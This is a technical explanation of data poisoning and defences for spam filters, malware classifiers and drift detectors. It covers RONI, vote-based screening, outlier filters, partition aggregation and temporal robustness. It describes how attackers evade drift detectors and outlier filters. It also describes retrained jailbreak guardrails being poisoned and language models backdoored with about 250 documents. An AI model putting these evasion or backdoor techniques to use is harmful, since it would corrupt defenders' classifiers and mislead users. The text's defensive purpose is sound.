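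### Attacks on drift detectors

Yang and colleagues tested these ideas on two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent, which chose the 500 files that analysts would examine. The attacker knew 10% of the training data, built his own models from it, and designed one set of changes that he could add to any malware. On the Windows files, he could change only the 17 features that Severi and colleagues had identified.

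Larger changes to the malware worked better against the classifier alone. The smallest set of changes got about 78% of Windows malware through, and the largest got up to 100% through. But when the operator also used CADE, making already large changes even larger could reduce the attacker's overall success. The altered malware looked harmless to the classifier but unlike any known harmless file, so CADE put it near the top of the analysts' queue.

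Transcendent reacted differently because it measures how far a file lies from the boundary between malware and harmless files. For each class, it calculates the share of training files that fit the class no better than the new file does. If p is this share for the predicted class and q is the highest share for any other class, the file's score is

p · (1 − q)

Transcendent sends the files with the lowest scores to analysts. Malware that the attacker has pushed far onto the harmless side of the classifier's boundary can get a high score, even if it is far from the average harmless file. Extreme changes that would let CADE detect malware can therefore help it get past Transcendent.

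An operator could run both detectors and send analysts some files from each list. To stay off both lists, an attacker would need malware that lies well inside the harmless side and close to the average harmless file. Yang and colleagues did not test this combination.

They also tested backdoor poisoning, adding the same changes to harmless files and then training the classifier on them. On the Android apps, 4,000 poisoned files raised the attack's success rate against the classifier alone from 72% to 88% when the attacker changed at most 50 features. On the Windows files, poisoning added little when the changes were largest, because the unpoisoned classifier already missed nearly all the altered malware.

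More poison sometimes made the overall attack less successful. CADE's neural network has to reconstruct each training file from a short list of numbers, which serves as the file's position, so different files need different positions. As the number of poisoned files grew, the space around the average harmless file became crowded, and the network moved files with the attacker's mark further out. In one Windows test, increasing the poison from 100 to 1,000 files doubled the average distance between marked malware and the average harmless file. A larger version of the network had more room and showed no such increase on the Windows files.

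An operator shouldn't depend on this effect, because attackers can use their own models to look for an amount of poison that works. The poisoning tests are also weak evidence of how easily an attacker could get past the selection step. Yang and colleagues added only poisoned files during retraining, so these did not compete with genuinely new files for the 500 places.

### When labels change

Even without an attacker, the first label on a new file is often wrong. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian et al., 2015) cites an industry report in which antivirus products detected 66% of malware within a day, 72% within a week and 93% within a month.

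Their own data set held 1.1 million files that people submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. Among files with more than one scan, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, while only 0.25% lost at least five. Antivirus companies try hard to avoid false alarms, so an early "malicious" verdict is usually reliable but an early "harmless" verdict often changes.

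This pattern suits malware developers who test their programs on VirusTotal before release. A program tested this way will probably start with a "harmless" label, and a detector trained on that label learns to let it through.

Miller and colleagues measured the cost of late corrections by retraining a detector every week under different assumptions. They scanned the files again at least eight months after the collection ended and treated the results as the correct labels. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught:

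| Labels used for training | Malware caught |
|---|---|
| Only the verdicts available at the time | 76% |
| Correct labels four weeks after a file first appeared | 80% |
| Correct labels one week after a file first appeared | 84% |
| Correct labels immediately | 92% |

The two middle figures are upper limits, because antivirus products may miss a file for much longer than four weeks. The last figure is for a detector that gets correct labels immediately, which many published tests assume but nobody could build.

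An operator can label new examples both early and well. In this experiment, new files went into the training set immediately with the labels available at the time, and the labels were corrected later. The mail filter's operator could likewise train on each batch immediately, then recheck its "legitimate" labels after one week and after four weeks.

Examples that will stay in use for years need more care. Amalapuram and colleagues tried waiting one, three and eleven months before adding files to SEED's permanent store. An operator can train on these files in the meantime, as long as it can remove or relabel them later.

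### How much a few reviews help

Miller and colleagues also asked how much a small team of reviewers could improve the labels. Their system first accepted a "malicious" label if enough antivirus products agreed on it. It also relabelled a file as malicious if its own detector was very confident. It then sent the highest-scoring remaining files to reviewers and labelled the rest harmless.

At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the detector caught 72% of malware without reviews, 77% with 10 reviews a day and 89% with 80. It would have caught 91% if every file had been labelled correctly from the moment it arrived. Reviewing 80 files a day, roughly one new file in 15, therefore recovered nearly all the detections lost to poor early labels.

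Miller and colleagues sent reviewers the files most likely to be judged malicious, because the system would label unreviewed files as harmless anyway and only a "malicious" verdict could change a label. With the same 80 reviews a day, uncertainty sampling caught 17 percentage points less malware than this method at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The researchers also gave ten times the usual weight to files that reviewers had cleared, because the detector had classed these as malicious and correcting it required extra weight.

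Attackers can exploit this arrangement. Malware that the antivirus products miss and the detector gives a low score never reaches a reviewer, and the system adds it to the training set as harmless. Sending reviewers a random sample of low-scoring files would at least let the operator estimate how often this happens.

No human reviewers took part in the study, so the results show how valuable a few good labels are, but not how accurately people would produce them. The simulated reviewer gave the label from the later antivirus scans, with random mistakes in some tests. When it recognised 90% of malware and mislabelled 5% of harmless files as malware, the share of malware the detector caught fell from 89% to 82%. Real mistakes would be less random, because attackers design malware to look harmless and several reviewers might fall for the same trick.

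### Language models as labellers

A language model can read far more reports than a team of analysts, but its labels still need checking. *Trident* used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to classify 1,000 files based on sandbox reports of their behaviour. The model recognised 96.2% of the malware but labelled 8.8% of the harmless files malicious. If it had the same error rate on a mail batch with 3,500 legitimate messages, it would add about 308 of them to the pool as malicious.

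The model was more reliable when it wrote rules that the researchers could test. It examined 4,307 malware samples and wrote 13,998 detection rules based on their suspicious behaviour. The researchers ran the rules on 7,006 files known to be harmless. One rule flagged any program that changed the computer's internet proxy settings, but 158 harmless files did this too. The researchers removed rules that flagged harmless files or failed other checks, which left 8,648.

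Trident combines these rules with the language model's verdicts and an ordinary classifier. Without retraining, it caught 96.4% of malware over the following year at a false positive rate of 0.03%, compared with 95.8% at 0.08% for a classifier updated monthly. Operators might therefore need fewer new labels if they used features that attackers find harder to change, such as a program's behaviour. But the files date from 2019 and 2020, and the language model is several years newer, so its training data may have included information about some of the malware.

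## Screening a batch without throwing out the new attack

Many poisoned examples have correct labels, so the operator also has to screen each batch before training. Screening methods look for examples that harm the model or look unusual. The first examples of a new attack often do both, so screening can discard them too.

### Rejection on negative impact

The most direct test is to train on a message and see what gets worse. Nelson and colleagues proposed this as a defence against their own attacks on SpamBayes and called it Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. The operator takes each candidate message through five steps:

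1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing pool for training and 50 for testing.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Count how many more of the 50 test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Do this five times with fresh draws and take the average.
5. Reject the candidate if the average is above a set limit.

The effect is visible because the training sets are tiny. A single message can noticeably change a filter trained on 21 messages, but it would usually change a filter trained on 70,000 too little to measure.

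The team tried RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven versions of the dictionary attack, which fills spam with ordinary words. On average, each dictionary message reduced the filter's correct verdicts on legitimate mail by at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam message reduced them by more than 4.4. Any limit between those figures caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam.

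Nelson and colleagues call these results preliminary. About half of the 50 test messages were legitimate, so training on even ordinary spam could reduce the filter's correct verdicts on those legitimate messages by more than a sixth. In a weekly batch of several thousand messages, a few harmless ones would probably exceed the limit by chance.

RONI could not distinguish the focused attack from ordinary spam. That attack targets a single future message, so it may not reduce accuracy on the 50 old messages used for testing. Suciu and colleagues describe a variant for use after such an attack has succeeded, when the operator knows which input the classifier got wrong. The variant trains many small models that classify that input correctly, adds the same training example to each, and counts how many then misclassify the input. It repeats this for other training examples, rejects those that cause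 the most errors, and then gradually lowers the number of errors needed for rejection.

Both versions test examples one at a time. StingRay, the attack Suciu and colleagues built against malware detectors, exploits this. It runs a similar test on each planted app and drops any that does too much damage alone, so the remaining apps cause the error only in combination.

RONI also takes a lot of computing. Running five trials on each of the mail filter's 7,000 weekly candidates would take 35,000 training runs, plus the runs without the candidate. SpamBayes could do this quickly because it only counts words. If each run took a minute, as it might for a neural network, the 35,000 runs would take 24 days on one machine.

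### Moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues also tried leaving the attack messages in the pool and adjusting the filter's two thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as legitimate mail, so higher thresholds might still separate them. The operator trains a filter on half of the pool, scores the other half, and calculates for each possible threshold t

g(t) = S(t) / (S(t) + H(t))

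where S(t) is the number of spam messages that score below t and H(t) is the number of legitimate messages that score above it. As t rises, g(t) rises from 0 to 1. The team put the lower threshold where g(t) was 0.05 and the upper one where it was 0.95. A second version used 0.10 and 0.90.

With these thresholds, the filter never marked legitimate mail as spam, however large the attack, and it marked only a moderate amount of it "unsure". But it marked almost all spam "unsure" too, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the pool. If the operator delivers unsure mail to the inbox, users get nearly all the spam. If the operator puts unsure mail in a separate folder, users have to search through the spam for real messages.

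### Voting among time slices

Most attacks are short compared with the training window. In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008) relied on this to clean the training data of detectors that learn what normal network traffic looks like. Their method divides past traffic into slices of a few hours and trains a small model on each. Every model then votes on whether each packet, or unit of network data, in the batch under review is normal or abnormal. If the share of "abnormal" votes exceeds a threshold V, the operator leaves the packet out of training. A model whose own slice contained an attack may accept that attack as normal, but the other models outvote it.

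The team had 500 hours of traffic from three servers. They used 300 hours to train 100 models on three hours each, screened another 100 hours to train the final detector, and tested it on the remaining 100. They did this with two detectors, Anagram and Payl.

| Detector and server | Attacks caught, unscreened | Attacks caught, screened | False positive rate, unscreened | False positive rate, screened |
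|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% | 77% | 0.8% | 6.6% |
| Payl, www | 40% | 61% | 6.0% | 10.4% |
| Payl, lists | 64% | 87% | 64.1% | 2.4% |

Without screening, Anagram caught nothing because its training data contained the same attacks and it had learned them as normal. Cretu and colleagues reported results for the values of V that gave the best detection, so an operator who had to choose V in advance might do worse.

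The vote fails against a patient attacker. If an attack appears in at least a fraction 1 − V of the slices, too few models flag it for the vote to reject it. When Cretu and colleagues set V to 0.35 and put one attack packet into every slice and into the data being screened, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. They suggested that sites share models of the traffic they reject, so that each site could recheck traffic it had accepted but another had rejected. An attacker would then need to run the same long campaign against all the sites at once.

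The vote also delays learning from legitimate changes. With 100 three-hour slices and V at 0.35, traffic from a new application has to appear in 65 slices before the vote accepts it, which takes about eight days. An attacker who can keep sending for eight days will also get their traffic accepted.

Voting can also screen labelled examples by comparing the models' classifications with the labels. Suppose the mail filter's operator trains a separate model on each of the past ten weeks of mail and rejects any training example that most of the models classify differently from its label. If the filter misses a new phishing campaign, the older models would also classify its messages as legitimate. The operator would then lose its examples of the campaign, even though an analyst had correctly labelled them malicious.

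### Removing outliers

Outlier filters give each example a score for how unusual it is and remove the highest-scoring ones. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five of them:

| Filter | What it measures |
|---|---|
| L2 | Distance from the average of all examples with the same label |
| Slab | The same distance, but only along the line between the malicious and legitimate averages |
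| Loss | How badly a model trained on all the data fits the example |
| SVD | How much of the example lies outside the main patterns in the data |
| k-NN | Distance to the example's fifth-nearest neighbour |

Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of each class. The attacker could add only 3% to the training data, so a filter that ranked the poisoned examples as the most unusual would have removed them all. None of the older attacks that the team tried got past the filters, but the team's own attacks did, and they raised the error rate of a linear classifier on real spam and legitimate mail from 3% to 24%. The training set held 4,137 messages, so the attacker needed to add only about 124.

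The attacks combined two methods. One was to put many poisoned examples close together. An example with five close neighbours looks normal to the k-NN filter, even if the whole group lies far from everything else. A tight group also changes what the SVD filter treats as a main pattern and what the loss filter treats as a good fit. Koh and colleagues proved that grouping need not weaken an attack on two common kinds of linear classifier. If the set of examples that a filter accepts is fixed and convex, copies of two distinct examples, one for each label, can do whatever a more varied set could. Removing exact duplicates would not help much, since the attacker can vary the copies slightly.

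Grouping works less well against the L2 and slab filters because a few examples hardly move a class average. The attacker instead calculates which examples will do the most damage while staying just inside these filters' limits. This calculation is very slow if done exactly. One shortcut is to choose a classifier that makes many errors on new data but fits the training data well, and then work out which examples would make the operator's training produce it.

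This attacker had major advantages because he knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, and could choose the labels of his examples. The filters were also automatic, and a person could have noticed something odd about the poisoned messages, which were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any readable text. The results show that a filter's success against older attacks is weak evidence of how it will do against an attacker who designs his examples around it.

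Filters that look for outliers in a neural network's internal values have the same weakness. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) notes that these filters also assume poisoned examples lie far from clean ones, and that stronger attacks break them by violating that assumption.

### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

An operator can also correct a suspect label and keep the example. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) does this by comparing each training example with the k other training examples most similar to it. If the share of these neighbours with the most common label is at least η, the example takes that label.

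The team tested relabelling on three small data sets: spam, medical data and images of handwritten digits. Each training set had 100 examples, and the attacker flipped the labels that would do the most damage. With 20% of the labels flipped, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6 times its original level. Relabelling brought it back to about the original level on the spam and medical data, and to slightly above it on the digits. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse.

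The settings depend on how much poison the operator expects. In tests on the medical data, a larger k worked better against heavy poisoning, while a smaller one was slightly better against light poisoning or none. Paudice and colleagues chose k using 100 trusted examples that the attacker could not change.

Relabelling does nothing against the dictionary attack, because its messages are already correctly labelled. Attackers may also defeat it by grouping their examples, since each mislabelled example would then have neighbours with the same false label. Paudice and colleagues left attacks that use coordinated examples for later research.

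Relabelling samples of a new attack can be worse than removing them. Suppose criminals start copying a delivery company's genuine parcel notices, and an analyst correctly labels the first copies malicious. The copies' nearest neighbours are the genuine notices, so the method relabels the copies as legitimate, and the operator then trains its filter to let the campaign through.

### When the new attack is also an outlier

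Outlier filters throw out the kind of file that, as *Trident* notes, malware researchers often send to experts for labelling and then train on.

RONI can also reject a real new attack. The fake parcel notices share most of their words with genuine ones, so training on them as malicious raises the scores of those words. The filter may then misjudge some of the genuine notices among the 50 test messages, which can lead RONI to reject the fakes. The filter still needs to learn the campaign, but the operator may have to add more genuine notices to the pool to limit these errors.

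An invented example shows how the filter setting affects both problems. Each of the mail filter's weekly batches of 7,000 now contains 100 examples of a new attack and 100 poisoned examples. The operator keeps ten weeks of data. The mail filter starts to catch the new attack once the pool holds 80 examples of it, and the poisoning succeeds once the pool holds 150 poisoned examples.

| | Strict: remove the most unusual 5% | Lenient: remove the most unusual 1% |
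|---|---|---|
| Messages removed | 350 | 70 |
| New-attack examples removed | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Poisoned examples removed | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Other messages removed | 180 of 6,800 | 20 of 6,800 |
| Filter catches the new attack after | 4 batches | 1 batch |
| Poisoning succeeds after | Never | 3 batches |

The strict setting stops the poisoning because it lets through only ten poisoned examples a week, so a ten-week pool never holds more than 100. But it delays learning by three weeks, so the classifier misses about 4,100 more messages from a campaign of 200 a day, like the one in the earlier examples.

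The strict setting looks worse if the attacker adapts. If he makes his poisoned messages more typical, so that strict screening removes only 20 of the 100, the poisoning succeeds after two batches, and the filter still needs four to learn the new attack. Strict screening slows learning whatever the attacker does, but helps against poisoning only if the poisoned messages look unusual.

Changing the setting can't solve this, because the screen uses the same score for both groups. The operator needs another measurement on which new attacks and poison differ.

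### Telling drift from poison

In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) looked for such a measurement in how a classifier responds to noise, assuming it already has a backdoor. Random changes to a marked malicious input may damage the mark, which should flip the verdict. A merely new input has no mark to damage, so its score should change less.

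To test an input, they replace some of its most important features with values from a randomly chosen training example, and repeat this many times. They then average the classifier's raw malware scores. If m(0) is the score without changes and m(k) is the average after k features have changed, the result is

100 · |m(k) − m(0)| / |m(0)|

They increase k step by step because small changes may leave the mark intact, while very large ones alter the verdict on any input.

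In the first experiment, the classifiers separated normal network traffic from traffic that criminals use to control infected computers. The team trained each classifier without one kind of traffic, which then stood in for drift. They poisoned 5% of the normal training examples and kept the eight classifiers on which the backdoor worked more than 75% of the time. For one of these, with Gmail as the unfamiliar traffic, changing 100 features moved the average score by:

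- about 225% for inputs with the mark
- about 150% for Gmail
- 25% to 75% for familiar traffic

The gap between poison and drift is useful but not wide. The best limit for flagging poison was between 140% and 160%, and Gmail's average falls within that range. At this noise level, such a limit would probably flag much of the new Gmail traffic as poisoned. The test worked better with unfamiliar traffic from a criminal network called Tinba. The scores for that traffic moved no more than those for familiar traffic.

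On Android apps, marked malware again responded most strongly to noise, followed by unfamiliar malware. Yudin and colleagues give no detection rates for this experiment and describe their results overall as preliminary.

They also tried two methods, each built for only half of the problem. DUBIOUS, an earlier noise test for backdoors, caught 96% of marked inputs in the network traffic but was wrong 32% of the time overall, mostly because it flagged normal traffic. With Gmail as the unfamiliar traffic, it was wrong 72% of the time. CADE, a drift detector, did not separate drifting Android apps from poisoned ones.

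The noise test also cannot detect the first poisoned batch before training, because it works only once the classifier has learned the backdoor. It detects malicious inputs that depend on the mark to pass, but the poisoned training examples are harmless files, which a classifier may still classify as harmless when noise damages the mark. An operator could train a trial version on the new batch and run the test on recent traffic, but this would miss a mark that the attacker has not yet used on malware.

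Korycki and Krawczyk proposed a drift detector that trains a small neural network to compress and reconstruct recent data. It signals drift when the network can no longer reconstruct new data well. The training limits the influence of corrupted examples. They report that the detector was highly robust in their experiments, including those with few labels, but they did not design it to find backdoors.

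Research on this problem is still at an early stage. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no earlier attack on malware drift detectors. In their tests, Transcendent was much easier to evade when it used an ordinary classifier's internal values than when it used those of a network trained to keep malware and harmless files far apart. Even the version that was harder to evade was not designed to tell a new attack from a poisoned example.

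### Hold, review or discard

No filter reliably separates the two, so an operator should rarely discard a suspicious example just because of its score. The operator can instead hold the example out of training for a while or send it to an analyst.

Review often takes less time than it seems, because campaign messages and poisoned ones both tend to arrive as near-copies, which an analyst can judge as a group. Suppose the operator in the example above uses the strict setting. The 80 messages from the new attack form 4 groups, the 90 poisoned ones form 10, and the other 180 are all different, so an analyst has 194 decisions to make. At five minutes each, these take about 16 hours a week. Discarding all 350 messages would let through about 4,100 more malicious messages over three weeks, which would waste 4,100 hours at the earlier estimate of an hour per message. Grouping also makes the concentrated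 attacks described by Koh and colleagues easier to spot, because an unusual message with dozens of near-copies stands out.

The analyst has to ask what the sender would gain from a message if nobody trained on it, as well as whether the message is malicious. A new phishing message needs a link, an attachment or a request. A message full of rare words that sells nothing has little purpose except to influence a filter. This question won't settle every case. In the attack that Kaspersky's engineers tried, for example, a real phishing link could come with headers copied from a rival company. The analyst could accept that message as an example of phishing but keep its headers out of training.

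Operators can automate some of the review of programs and web requests. Cretu and colleagues proposed sending suspect traffic to a closely monitored copy of the real server to see whether it does any harm. One monitoring system made the server 44 times slower, but if the operator sends only 0.1% of legitimate requests there, the average request takes 4.3% longer. Running suspect traffic this way can confirm a real attack, but poison made from harmless files would pass because it does nothing wrong when it runs.

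Holding suits examples that analysts have no time to review. After a week or two, more users may have reported the same campaign, or antivirus products may have changed their verdicts. In the meantime, the operator can test how the held examples would change the classifier. Korycki and Krawczyk describe drift detectors that give an early warning before they confirm a change. At the warning, the system starts storing recent examples and training a new classifier on them in the background, but it replaces the old one only if the detector confirms the change. A mail filter's operator could similarly train a trial version on the held messages and compare its verdicts with the current filter's. The wait should have a time limit, or an attacker could fill the store with decoys and delay training on a real campaign hidden among them.

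Discarding a group makes sense once an analyst has decided that it is poison, or when the operator has plenty of similar examples from more trusted sources. The operator should still keep a copy outside the training pool, because it can help find related messages that entered the pool in earlier batches.

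## Training so that a few bad examples cannot decide the result

Screening lets some poisoned examples through, so an operator may also want a training method that limits their damage. The method with the clearest guarantee trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes a majority vote of their predictions. A handful of poisoned examples can't change the result unless the vote is close. The same protection also keeps the first few examples of a real attack from changing the result.

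### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe three steps:

1. Assign each training example to one of k parts by a fixed rule. For mail, the rule might turn the text of a message into a large number, divide it by k and use the remainder.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Let every model classify each new input, and take the verdict with the most votes.

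The rule that assigns an example to a part must depend only on that example. If the operator assigned messages in order of arrival, one extra message would move every later one to a different part and could change all the models. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random numbers that training uses.

One inserted example then changes one part and at most one vote. The guarantee makes no assumption about how much harm the example does inside its part, so it holds even if the attacker gains full control of that model. Suppose that a models call a message malicious and b call it legitimate. Each poisoned example can at worst move one vote from the first group to the second, so after r insertions the counts are a − r and b + r. If ties count as malicious, the verdict stands as long as

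r ≤ (a − b) / 2

Deleting an example also changes one part. Altering an example counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part. The margin can't exceed k, so no verdict can be guaranteed to hold after more than k/2 changes.

With 250 parts, the mail filter's 70,000 items give each model about 280. If 200 models classify a message as malicious and 50 as legitimate, the verdict can withstand 75 poisoned examples. A unanimous verdict can withstand 125, or 0.18% of the pool. A dictionary attack with a 1% share would put almost three messages into the average part, far more than the vote is guaranteed to withstand. The guarantee is much weaker when the models are closely split. If 130 models classify a new campaign as malicious and 120 as legitimate, six poisoned examples could be enough to let it through.

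Every change to the training data that results from the attack counts towards the guarantee's limit, including indirect changes. If the operator lets the current classifier label new examples, one poisoned message could change the labels of many others. Generating extra training examples creates a similar problem. *Rapid Poison* (2026) studies guardrails that are retrained on variants of each submitted jailbreak, written by a language model. In its set-up, 300 submissions became 1,000 variants in a training set of 6,000, so 18 poisoned submissions could supply up to 1% of the set. If the variants of one submission went to different parts of the training set, they could change several votes.

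The operator can prevent this by putting all variants of a submission in the same part. It could do the same with all reports from one account, so the guarantee would be stated in accounts instead of messages.

### What the vote costs

Splitting the training data into more parts allows a larger voting margin but leaves each model with less data. Levine and Feizi measured both effects in image classification. The table's last column gives the number of training examples that could be inserted or deleted with the vote still guaranteed correct for half of the test images.

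| Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| 50,000 photos in ten classes | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 50,000 photos in ten classes | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

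On the photos and traffic signs, using more parts reduced both accuracy and protection because the weaker models disagreed more often. Sorting mail into two classes may be easier than sorting photos into ten, but an operator would have to test that on its own data.

Accuracy fell much less when the attacker could change only labels. The models could then share features learned from all the images without their labels, and each used its own part of the data only for a final step. With 250 parts, the vote classified 90% of the photos correctly and tolerated 124 changed labels, almost the maximum. Someone attacking a mail filter also writes messages, so the filter's operator would need shared features from a source the attacker can't influence, such as a language model trained elsewhere on data the operator trusts.

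The ensemble also catches a real attack only if enough of its models vote to flag it. If the pool receives 300 examples of a new attack, each of the 250 models gets about one on average, but by chance about 75 get none. Suppose the filter is SpamBayes and the attack uses a word found in no other mail. A single model trained on all 300 examples would give the word a spam score of 0.998. A model with one example would give it 0.75, and a model with none would leave it at a neutral 0.5.

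The next table assumes that any model catches the attack once it has three examples, and that the pool gains 100 examples a week.

| Parts | Poisoned examples tolerated, at most | New-attack examples needed for half the models to catch it | Weekly batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | about 27 | 1 |
| 50 | 25 | about 134 | 2 |
| 250 | 125 | about 670 | 7 |

As the protection increases, so does the delay. The delay would be smaller for a model whose response depends on the proportion of attack examples in its training data, because splitting the pool leaves that proportion roughly the same in every part.

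An operator can avoid some of the delay by also running an ordinary filter trained on the whole pool and blocking any message that either the filter or the vote flags. The ordinary filter would learn the new campaign quickly, and an attacker who poisoned it to let an older attack through would still have to change the vote. This arrangement doesn't protect against an attacker who wants legitimate mail blocked, and it blocks every legitimate message that either the filter or the vote wrongly flags.

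Other voting methods are less useful for a filter. Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the pool, and *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) derives a guarantee for it. But one poisoned example can land in several samples, and Levine and Feizi report larger guarantees on digits and photos when each model trains on a separate part of the pool. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second vote between the two leading classes, which improved guaranteed accuracy on images by up to 3–4%. This would not help a filter with only two classes, because the second vote would repeat the first.

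### The lethal dose conjecture

The trade-off may be unavoidable. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that if the most data-efficient learning method needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, no method can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. The exact limit may differ from N/n by a constant factor, which the conjecture does not specify. The conjecture assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can delete examples as well as insert them.

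The reasoning is that if N/n of the N examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains one on average. For a message that the best method could classify after 280 clean examples, the mail filter's limit would be on the order of 250 poisoned examples. For a harder message that needed 7,000 clean examples, the limit would be on the order of 10.

Wang and colleagues prove this relationship for three simplified problems:

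- The learner can only memorise, because the labels of different inputs are unrelated.
- The learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to find out which label goes with which group.
- The inputs of each class form a round cloud of points, and all the clouds have the same spread.

The proofs also do not cover some learning methods, such as one that always gives the same answer regardless of its training data. The limit remains a conjecture for real mail or malware.

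The memorising case shows why unusual legitimate mail is easy to poison. With m equally common inputs, a learner needs about m examples before it is likely to have seen a particular one. A pool of N examples contains only about N/m copies of that input, and the attacker needs to change only those. If the mail filter's pool holds seven appointment notices from a small clinic and nothing else resembles them, about seven poisoned messages might be enough to change how the filter classifies such notices. Adding thousands of newsletters to the pool would not raise that number.

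If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as its models use the most data-efficient method. Improving it then means finding models that learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues did this by training on randomly altered copies of each image, which doubled the number of changes to the training data that the vote tolerated on photos and more than tripled it on traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

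The conjecture concerns attacks on one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it may overstate the power of attacks on many inputs at once, because each input may need different poisoned examples. That argument is weaker for mail, because different messages share many words. This overlap let the dictionary attack use the same poisoned messages to disrupt the filtering of a large part of all legitimate mail.

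### Measuring an attack by its dates

A guarantee against 125 poisoned examples is of little use if the attacker can easily send 1,000. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), Wang and Feizi therefore measure attacks in time and put no limit on the number of examples. An attack's earliness is the time from its first poisoned example to the end of data collection, and its duration is the time from its first poisoned example to its last. If an attacker poisons the data in weeks 3 to 5 and collection ends after week 10, the earliness is eight weeks and the duration is three.

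Wang and Feizi assume that attackers can't backdate examples. A mail filter's operator should therefore record when each message first arrived and ignore the header date, which the sender sets.

Their defence trains a new model each period and takes a vote among the k most recent models. The mail filter could keep ten models, each trained on one week's batch. An attacker who tampered with one batch could change only one vote, whether they added 2,000 messages or filled the whole batch. If all ten models would otherwise agree, no attack that began within the last four weeks could change the verdict.

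Longer training windows weaken this protection. If each model trains on n weeks of data, an attack that lasts d weeks can reach d + n − 1 models. A two-week attack on models with three-week windows could change four votes.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 91,329 news headlines, using 24 monthly models to sort them into 41 categories. For a sizeable share of the headlines, the models' vote was provably safe from attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier or lasted up to 6–9 months. Even without an attacker, a single model trained on the latest month was right only 54% of the time.

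Adding older data helped some categories and hurt others. When Wang and Feizi trained a model on the latest twelve months instead of only the latest month, accuracy fell from 59% to 26% on world news but rose from 42% to 57% on college news. Similarly, an operator's older models might still recognise ordinary invoices but vote wrongly on phishing.

This vote, like the one Cretu and colleagues used to screen network traffic, fails against a patient attacker and delays learning. With ten weekly models and ties counted as malicious, the vote cannot catch a new campaign until five batches have arrived and half the models have trained on it. A filter that learns the campaign from the first batch would catch it four weeks sooner, so at 200 messages a day the vote would let through about 5,500 more.

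### Holding new data before training

An operator can also hold every new example for a set time before adding it to the training pool. With a two-week hold, an attacker has to start two weeks earlier to affect the same release. The hold gives detection methods more data to work with before the attack succeeds, a benefit Wang and Feizi suggest for time-based defences generally, but it does not remove poisoned examples by itself.

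Whether that is worth the delay depends on how often someone notices the poisoning. Suppose the operator has a 30% chance each week of finding a group of poisoned messages, and that once a year an attacker makes an attempt that would otherwise succeed and waste 36,000 hours. That figure is the earlier estimate for one day of errors as bad as those of the poisoned SpamBayes filter. Using the earlier figures for slow decay and sudden campaigns, about 147 more malicious messages get through every week for each week of delay, and each message wastes an hour.

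| Hold | Chance that the poison goes unnoticed | Hours lost to delay, per week | Hours saved, per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 70% | 147 | 208 |
| 2 weeks | 49% | 294 | 353 |
| 4 weeks | 24% | 588 | 526 |

With these invented figures, holding data for one or two weeks is worth the delay, but holding it for four weeks is not. If the attempts came every two years, none of the three holds would be worth it. A hold also helps much less against correctly labelled, harmless-looking backdoor examples, because users have no reason to complain about them and further scans will confirm their labels.

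The operator can reduce the delay in learning by holding back only examples labelled legitimate. An attacker who wants malicious mail let through usually needs such examples, while the filter learns to recognise a new campaign mainly from malicious ones. Evidence from malware labelling also supports this choice, since Miller and colleagues found that early "harmless" verdicts changed far more often than "malicious" ones.

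A selective hold won't stop a dictionary attack, because the attack's messages are correctly labelled malicious. The operator has to catch the attack by checking for false positives before release. The hold also leaves only malicious messages among the newest training examples, so the operator would have to balance them with legitimate mail of the same dates from a source that outsiders can't write to, such as its staff's outgoing messages.

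### When the count matters more than the share

The effect of some poisoning attacks depends on the poisoned share of the training data, which is how operators often describe poisoning. For example, the v/(1 − v) limit on how far an attacker can move a detector's average depends only on v, the attacker's share of new data. Backdoors in language models don't seem to depend on share in the same way.

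Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

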